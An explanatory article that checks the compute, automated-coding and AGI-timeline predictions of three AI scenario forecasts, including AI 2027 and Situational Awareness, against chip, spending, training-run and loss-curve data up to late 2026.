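# Accuracy of AI scenario forecasts on compute growth, automated coding and AGI timelines

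## The scenarios and the terms they use

A scenario forecast is a dated narrative of one possible future, detailed enough that readers can later check its predictions against events. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the form to make dated, numerical predictions about the computing power used to train AI systems, the automation of programming, and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything. Three of these forecasts, from 2021, 2024 and 2025, are now old enough to test in part, because many of their earlier dates have passed. Their dates for AGI are still in the future.

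### The three scenarios

The earliest scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), came out on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote a history of 2022, supposed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He put erratic but entertaining chatbots in 2022, a US-Chinese battle over computer chips in 2024, and AI assistants that do serious economic work in 2026.

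*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is closer to an argument than a story. It runs to 165 pages, and Aschenbrenner is a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He mostly extended trend lines, drawing on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip. He expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, by the end of the decade. In the opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

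Kokotajlo had meanwhile joined OpenAI. According to his later co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he left the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel he had promised in his 2021 story. The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from stumbling AI agents in mid-2025 to an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027. In the "race" ending, one of two, superintelligence arrives in December 2027.

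The team wrote this story forwards too. They drafted the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on to an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals of the future) and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had explained in 2021 that he wrote forwards because most authors pick an ending and arrange events to reach it. Writing forwards removes that temptation, but each guess builds on the previous one, so a mistake about 2025 carries through to 2027. The second ending is a partial exception, because the team added it to show a more hopeful outcome.

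### Stories and probabilities

An ordinary forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. A scenario describes hundreds of events, usually without probabilities, and is almost certain to be wrong about some of them. If a story makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Real events depend on one another, so the figure for a real story would differ, but each added detail still makes the whole story less likely to come true.

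Eli Lifland, another of the *AI 2027* team, said in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that a vague forecast is more likely to come true but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to work with. Kokotajlo made the same point to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and called scenarios a complement to conventional forecasting. He said that a possibility that sounds absurd sometimes turns out to consist of sensible steps once written down, while one that sounds respectable sometimes has plot holes that nobody can fix. For example, he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their own place in the world because his own story had reached the point where the question came up.

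Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge quickly from his 2021 story, and he challenged critics who would later use the divergence against him to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. This is a fair way to compare forecasters, but it does little to help a reader decide how far to rely on a particular date. That requires checking each prediction in the story separately against what happened.

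### Why 2027 was the mode and not the median

The *mode* of a forecast is the most likely date. The *median* is the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

An invented forecast shows how the two come apart:

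| Year of arrival | Chance in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 80% |
| After 2035, or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2029, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at more than two to one against arrival by the end of that year. The distribution is right-skewed because arrival cannot come before the present day but could be decades away.

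In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, the programming AI that the scenario places in March 2027. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050, after he adjusted for factors outside his models. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. All the model-based forecasts still had 2027 among the most likely years.

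Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander admitted that they kept the story in 2027 partly because that year was still Kokotajlo's mode and partly because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", much faster than the team expected.

Many readers missed the distinction between the mode and the median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers had exaggerated how far the forecast had moved by comparing the old mode with new median-based figures. The complaint was correct, but the group also conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently, and having 2027 in the original scenario's title made the mistake easy.

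### Units and measures

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *AI 2027* lists training compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, from 2023.

Numbers this large are easier to compare in factors of ten, each called an *order of magnitude*, or OOM. A hundredfold increase is 2 OOMs, and a threefold increase is about half an OOM. On the figures above, training compute grew about 67-fold, or 1.8 OOMs, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The scenario's fictional Agent-1, at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is 2.3 OOMs above GPT-4.

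Researchers also keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same hardware. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. *Effective compute* combines the amount of compute with algorithmic efficiency. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* borrows its definition from researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends. They define effective compute as the increase in scale that would have been needed to match a model's performance without new methods. If a company uses ten times the compute and its new methods are ten times as efficient, its effective compute has grown a hundredfold. Aschenbrenner adds a third factor, "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step so that it can use abilities it already has.

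*Time horizon* measures what a model can do, unlike effective compute, which measures what goes into it. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters use the version developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, meaning that it succeeded about four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The 15 minutes is the person's working time, not the model's. By their analysis of METR's data, AIs were roughly five times faster than people on average.

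*Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a particular kind of work. If a team with AI makes five weeks' worth of progress in one week, its uplift is 5. Uplift on one task can be much larger than uplift on the whole project. If programming takes up five weeks of a ten-week project and AI makes it instantaneous, coding uplift is infinite, but the project still takes five weeks, so it runs only twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed in *Takeoff Forecast* that speeding up coding about 100-fold would make a company's algorithmic progress about 5 times as fast, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and argue about the results. Overall AI progress would speed up even less, because some of it comes from adding hardware. Jurkovic assumed that algorithms accounted for half of overall progress in 2024, in which case doubling the speed of algorithmic progress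 makes overall progress only one and a half times as fast.

The last measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks (standard tests) so that models from different years can be compared. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 scores about 162. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 is 159 to 166, so a gap of a point or two between models means little. The trend is clearer, with the top score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

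### Milestones on the way to AGI

People who argue about when AGI will arrive often mean different things by the term. Aschenbrenner uses it to mean models as smart as PhDs or experts that can work beside people as colleagues. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, although the two sound similar. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which contains figures like these, largely drops the term and defines narrower milestones. The main ones, roughly from easiest to hardest, are as follows.

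An *Automated Coder* (AC) can replace a company's entire programming staff. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project described this as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AC may still do some tasks badly, as long as the company values it more than those engineers.

The *Superhuman Coder* (SC), from *AI 2027*, is the older and stricter milestone. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would have 3,000 agents, each doing in a day the coding that takes its best engineer a month.

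A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) also has to decide what is worth coding. The forecasters call this skill research taste, which covers choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the 2025 scenario, an SAR had to meet the same 30-fold requirements as an SC. The later model drops those requirements, and an SAR only has to make human researchers unnecessary. SAR forecasts from April 2025 and December 2025 therefore use slightly different definitions.

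*Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. When the AI Futures Project uses the term AGI, it now means TED-AI. As a test, the developers imagine giving the system to a large technology company today. After three months of preparation, it should be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

### The chain from compute to AGI

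The forecasts for 2027 and after share one line of reasoning. Companies buy more computing power and find better algorithms, so effective compute grows and models improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland say coding improves early because examples of code are plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works, whereas it is hard to check whether a research idea was good. AIs that code well let researchers run experiments faster. Those experiments lead to better algorithms and therefore better AIs, which at some point choose the experiments too.

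One step of the 2025 forecast shows how much this loop matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. If it wasn't, they estimated that people working without AI help and with a fixed supply of hardware would need about four years to get from one to the other. With help from AIs that kept improving, the median in their simulation was 0.3 years, or less than four months. Aschenbrenner relied on the same mechanism on a larger scale, with hundreds of millions of AGIs fitting a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The 2021 story stops in 2026 and has only the beginning of the chain. Its one loop, AI that helps to design chips, has a small effect.

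Researchers can measure the early links much better than the late ones. Outsiders can estimate training compute even when a company publishes nothing. Aschenbrenner's estimates for GPT-4, taken from Epoch AI, range from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fivefold spread that is tolerable when the forecasts are about hundredfold jumps. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because the leading companies have stopped publishing their improvements. Coding ability can be measured with many benchmarks and with time horizon, but long tasks are expensive to build and to time people on. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027.

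He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, but the data did not exist. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also favors uplift, on the grounds that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle how its growth will change and that uplift is a more direct measure. Uplift is hard to measure accurately, however. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic's researchers reported productivity gains of more than 100%, but also a METR experiment in which people consistently overestimated how much AI was helping them.

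The forecasters rely mainly on judgement for the period between automated coding and AGI. The AI Futures Model's developers say that only some of its inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo had limited trust in the model's date for automated coding, and less in its estimate of how fast progress would be after that.

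## Training compute: projections and measurements

Compute has more public data than the other steps in these forecasts, because data centres are hard to hide and chip sellers publish financial accounts. "Compute growth" can mean growth in the world's stock of AI chips, in the part of that stock that a leading company can use, or in the number of operations in one training run. The stock can double while the largest run stays the same size. Something close to this seems to have happened in 2025, which is why the same forecasts look accurate on some measures and inaccurate on others.

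### How AI 2027 projected compute

Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that the world's stock of AI chips would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024, and a newer chip with 2.5 times its processing performance counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

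One factor is chip efficiency. Historically, chips have become about 1.35 times as powerful each year for the same area of silicon. Dean took this trend from Epoch AI and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to have six times the performance of the H100. Rubin is also about 2.4 times as large, so the gain for a given area is 2.5 times over three years, close to the 2.46 times that the trend implies.

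The other is the amount of chip area that factories turn out, which Dean expected to grow 1.65 times a year. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had silicon wafers to spare, since AI chips took up at most 3% of its advanced production lines in 2023. Dean saw tighter bottlenecks in advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and in the fast memory itself. He assumed that capacity at both would double each year, then divided by 1.2 because the parts were getting harder to make. That gives roughly 1.65, and 1.35 × 1.65 gives the 2.25 after rounding.

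A leading company's compute grows faster than the world's if its share rises. Dean used OpenAI as his example and projected that its share of the world's AI compute would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Multiplying that by the world's yearly growth factor of 2.25 gives 3.4, which compounds to about fortyfold growth over three years.

| Dean's projection | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
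|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents produced in the year | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| World stock at the end of the year | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Spending on AI data centres | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Average in use by the leading company | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 15 million (last quarter) |

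Dean then divided the company's compute among its uses. He called the production and ownership figures informed forecasts, but this part only a best guess:

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating artificial training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AIs that do research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
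| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The big change in 2027 comes from the scenario's story, in which OpenBrain has plenty of automated researchers by then but too few chips to test their ideas, so it moves compute to experiments. Dean also expected *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, to fall from 60% of training compute in 2024 to 40% in 2026 and 5% at the end of 2027. The rest goes to *post-training*. Much of that is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developers' software rewards it for doing well.

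### One training run worked through

From these figures Dean worked out the size of the scenario's training runs. Agent-0, which OpenBrain trains from October 2024 to May 2025, takes 10²⁷ FLOP. Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026, and Agent-2 takes 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027. Readers can reproduce the figure for Agent-1 in a few steps:

1. While Agent-1 is in training, the world has about 18 million H100-equivalents.
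2. The leading company uses 9% of them, or 1.62 million.
3. It gives 40% of those to training, or 648,000.
4. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Dean assumed that a company gets about 30% of the maximum, or 3 × 10¹⁴.
5. Training lasts eight months, or about 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds.

Multiplying 648,000 by 3 × 10¹⁴ and then by 2.1 × 10⁷ gives 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

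The third step is the weak one because it assumes that every chip the company uses for training is used on one model for eight months. A company that trains five models, or keeps retraining an old one, can use just as much compute without doing a run this large. It also matters how close together the chips are. Dean himself thought that OpenAI's largest pretraining run in 2024 had used about 100,000 H100s for four months, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI was renting several times as many chips by the end of that year, but from at least three suppliers, and he doubted that enough of them were close together for a larger run.

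### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner (2024) used a much simpler method, extending one trend in training compute and another in algorithmic efficiency, each worth about half an order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of 3.2, a year. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten each year, before any gains from unhobbling. His evidence for the compute trend was the growth from GPT-2, at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, to GPT-4. For algorithms he relied mostly on image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Data on language models was scarcer but suggested a similar rate.

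Aschenbrenner also expected the price of a leading training cluster to rise from about $500 million in the GPT-4 era to more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028. That is a 200-fold increase, or just under threefold a year if it takes five years.

His yearly growth rate for compute is almost the same as Dean's, 3.2 against 3.4, but the training runs come out very different. The table extends Aschenbrenner's trend from GPT-4, taking 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 as the starting point:

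| Date | Run in *AI 2027* | Aschenbrenner's trend |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1 × 10²⁷ (Agent-0) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ (Agent-1) | 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ (Agent-2) | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The scenario's first model is already four times above the trend, and the gap widens because OpenBrain trains Agent-2 for twelve months instead of eight. Whether "the compute forecasts" were right therefore depends on which forecast is being judged.

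Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined the limits set by electricity, chips, data and network delays, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Aschenbrenner's trend stays below that level until after 2030. Training compute in *AI 2027* would pass it in early 2029 if it kept growing from Agent-2's level by a factor of 3.4 a year, so the scenario was near the upper end of what Epoch AI thought physically possible.

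The starting point was also very uncertain. The study's estimates for the start of 2024 ranged from 150,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents each for Microsoft and Meta, and from 400,000 to 1.4 million each for Google and Amazon. Dean's figures fall in the middle of these ranges, but figures at either end would also have been defensible.

### Chips, data centres and spending

Outsiders can measure the world's stock of AI chips better than any other quantity in these forecasts, because chipmakers have strong reasons to report their sales to shareholders. Epoch AI uses financial reports and company disclosures to maintain an open database of AI chip sales.

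Dean's spending projections were, if anything, too low. He projected $600 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion in May 2026. Dean's and Epoch's figures may not cover exactly the same spending, and companies pay for some chips well before they can use them. Still, the definitions would have to differ greatly for actual spending to fall short of his projection.

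The largest data centres have also grown faster than before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), published in the same month as *AI 2027*, found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since the Colossus 1 data centre opened in August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, close to the 3.4-fold growth that Dean projected for the leading company, although one site holds only part of a company's compute.

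The latest chip figures are also high. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These have the computing power of 2 million H100s, which is what Dean estimated for world production in all of 2023. His forecast for all chips in 2026 averages 6.25 million H100-equivalents a quarter, so Broadcom's TPU shipments equalled nearly a third of that. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, as much as he had expected the whole industry to grow in a year.

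One good quarter for one supplier makes it unlikely that Dean overestimated production by much, given that he thought Nvidia had about 60% of the market in 2023 and 2024. The world total remains uncertain, because the figure covers only one quarter and one supplier.

Dean based his projection of chip production on TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and assumed that other producers would follow a similar trend. He treated Chinese chips separately only when dividing the world's stock among countries and companies. The lack of a separate projection for Chinese production has probably not mattered much so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a faster Chinese expansion would push the world's stock above Dean's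 projection and weaken his assumption that China's share stays flat.

### The leading company's share

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Dean had estimated their combined share at 11% at the end of 2024, with OpenAI at 5%, and expected the leading company's share to be 6% in the first part of 2025 and 9% in the second. The largest user of the three must account for at least a third of Epoch's combined figure, or 7–10% of the world total, so Dean's forecast for 2025 was about right or slightly low.

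The trend was also in the direction he expected. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole because of their revenue and funding. It expected this to continue for the rest of the year.

A company can't multiply its share of the world's compute by 1.5 each year for long. If it has 20% at the end of 2027, it will need all of it by the end of 2031. According to Epoch AI, the top developers, including the AI labs within Google and Meta, probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so their combined share can keep growing for a few years. After that, they can grow only as fast as factories make chips.

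Dean expected a wafer shortage to cut the growth of chip production from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. With chips still improving at 1.35 times a year, the total computing power of the chips produced each year would grow about 1.7 times annually. The compute of a company that had stopped gaining share would eventually grow at the same rate, which is half the yearly rate in the scenario. This expected slowdown is a good reason not to extend the 2025–2027 trend into the 2030s, when many forecasters put their median dates for AGI.

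How companies divide their compute internally is much harder to check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute and included a snapshot of the company's own figures. But Dean modelled his split on OpenAI, and his most striking numbers are for late 2027. Until more companies publish such figures over several years, outsiders cannot tell whether compute is shifting from training to experiments as he projected.

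### The largest training run

Here the scenario was wrong. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from early 2026, the scenario's own developers judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They stressed that their uncertainty was extremely wide, since companies say so little that a large run could have gone unnoticed. (Compute made up 7 of the 15 numerical predictions in that grading, so how to weight it matters for the overall result.)

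The scenario projected that OpenBrain would have finished Agent-1 by then, using 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 came from the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining run that Dean attributed to OpenAI in 2024, the scenario projected that the largest training run would grow more than tenfold in a year when the largest actual run may not have grown at all.

The estimates have risen since, but not to the level in the scenario. At the start of December 2026, Our World in Data published a chart of Epoch AI's training compute estimates for notable AI models. The highest is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. That is slightly less than the compute used for Agent-0, which OpenBrain finishes training in May 2025. On this estimate, the largest real training run was at least sixteen months behind the scenario, in which OpenBrain is by then halfway through a run twenty times as large.

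Aschenbrenner's forecast was far more accurate. His trend gives 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026, within 20% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, though the data are too uncertain to establish so close a match. Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is 0.48 OOMs a year if GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but ranges from about 0.4 to 0.6 across his range for GPT-4. Even so, half an OOM a year was a good forecast for the largest estimated run. That rate is a little slower than the long-run trend for notable models, which Our World in Data estimates at 4.3-fold growth a year since 2010, or 0.63 OOMs.

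The largest runs fell behind even though companies had about as many chips as Dean expected. One likely reason is that companies kept improving models they already had. The AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI probably made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by training one underlying model further in different ways. This is a common guess among outsiders, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. A company that works this way can spend 40% of its compute on training, as Dean assumed, without putting it all into one enormous model.

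### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He said that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes his remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

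10²⁶ FLOP is only five times the scenario's figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a fortieth of its figure for Agent-1. If forecasters had known in 2024 that a company would reach the frontier in 2026 with so little compute, they would have calculated their projections differently.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from public clues, pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement, which is qualified by "most", is consistent with its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But he now suggested that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, down from his earlier estimate of about 50,000. He also lowered his estimate for the company's next large pretraining run, in 2027, from 6 × 10²⁷ to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although the two figures use different number formats and aren't strictly comparable.

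The disclosure also casts doubt on the estimates for other companies. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, as Our World in Data notes. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. If outsiders overestimated those companies' compute as they did Anthropic's, the scenario's training runs were even further off than they appear. The error could also go the other way if a company did a huge run in secret. For the Agent-1 forecast to be correct, that run would have to be more than four times as large as the highest estimate for any known model and have finished by February 2026.

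### How much comes from better algorithms

Dean and Aschenbrenner both expected capability to depend on better algorithms as well as more training compute. But they needed a figure for how fast algorithms would improve, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of the gains attributed to compute came from algorithms. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

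Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly everything on them and later ones get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore built a statistical model that scores AIs' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale. This lets them compare two AIs that never took the same test, using other AIs' results to link the tests. They can then estimate how much less compute a later model needed to reach the same capability score.

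A sixfold gain each year is 0.78 OOMs, compared with Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Over three years it compounds to a factor of 216, against about 32 at his rate. At the higher rate, a model that Anthropic trained in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP would be as capable as one trained with about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP using the methods of early 2023. This would help explain how Claude could stay at the frontier with so little training compute.

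Any estimate of this kind depends on knowing how much compute went into each model. For recent models from the leading companies, researchers mostly have to guess. If the newest models in particular reached their scores with less compute than researchers guessed, algorithmic efficiency has been rising even faster than the published estimates.

Direct experiments give a much lower estimate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of these, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is 44-fold over six years, or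 about 1.9-fold a year.

The experiment leaves out post-training and anything that companies keep secret, and including them would raise the number. The gap may also be partly due to scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little or nothing in small training runs and help more as the runs get bigger. In his invented example, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word, might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Patel and Han's largest runs were about two million times smaller than GPT-4's, so they could have missed most of the benefit of a method like this.

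Methods whose benefit depends on scale complicate forecasts that treat compute and algorithms as separate trends. In Davidson's example, the method gives a fourfold gain only to developers who already have enough compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. If compute stops growing, some of what looked like algorithmic progress will stop too. This would weaken the argument that AIs could speed up progress enormously through better software alone. Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

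The division of progress between algorithms and compute also affects how strong the feedback loop in *AI 2027* can be, since AI researchers can improve algorithms quickly but can't quickly build new chip factories. *My picture of the present in AI* later estimated that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, where Jurkovic had assumed half. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress would then make overall progress 1.6 or 1.8 times as fast, instead of 1.5. The evidence against the scenario's compute figures therefore makes its controversial assumption of a strong feedback loop somewhat more plausible.

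Hardware remains important. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. METR, in its audit of Anthropic, did not find that training compute explained the company's recent acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute for experiments explains a large part of it. Forecasts based only on the largest training run leave out the compute used for experiments.

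### What the loss curves add

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the *pretraining loss* of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published losses for its own models in December. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. Researchers often convert it to *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options.

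Loss has an advantage over benchmarks because a model can never predict all text perfectly. It is also more directly related to compute, since researchers can forecast a model's loss fairly well from the size of its pretraining run. But loss doesn't measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows.

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

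The flat part of the curve supports the view that the largest training runs stopped growing for a while. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. If OpenAI's largest runs had grown as they do in *AI 2027*, its loss should have fallen much further by the end of 2025.

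The steep part of the curve, from GPT-5.3 onwards, is harder to interpret because bigger training runs, better algorithms and better data would all lower the loss, and the curve doesn't separate their effects. Some of the change may not be real. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text was small, and models divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the score. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Anthropic's curve uses different text and units, so only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's.

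Kaplan also compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's bigger pretraining run added only 10 points over GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

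This explains how capabilities could keep rising in 2025 while the largest training run did not grow. The 14-point yearly rise in the top ECI score began with the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year. Dean deserves some credit for expecting post-training to take half of all training compute in 2025 and more in 2026, but he also wrongly expected enormous training runs.

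The scenario's developers now think it plausible that companies could build a Superhuman AI Researcher from their existing pretrained models through post-training alone (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project had treated slower growth in training compute as a reason to push its dates back. If post-training is enough, a company could miss all of the scenario's training runs and still reach the later milestones soon after the scenario's dates.

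## The coding forecast behind AI 2027 and its critics

The March 2027 date for the scenario's superhuman coder (SC) is based on a separate forecast that doesn't use the scenario's enormous training runs. Lifland and Jurkovic built a simulation that starts from what AIs could do in early 2025 and estimates how long they will take to become SCs. Compute enters the simulation only as a steady source of progress, and they expected compute to grow half as fast from 2029.

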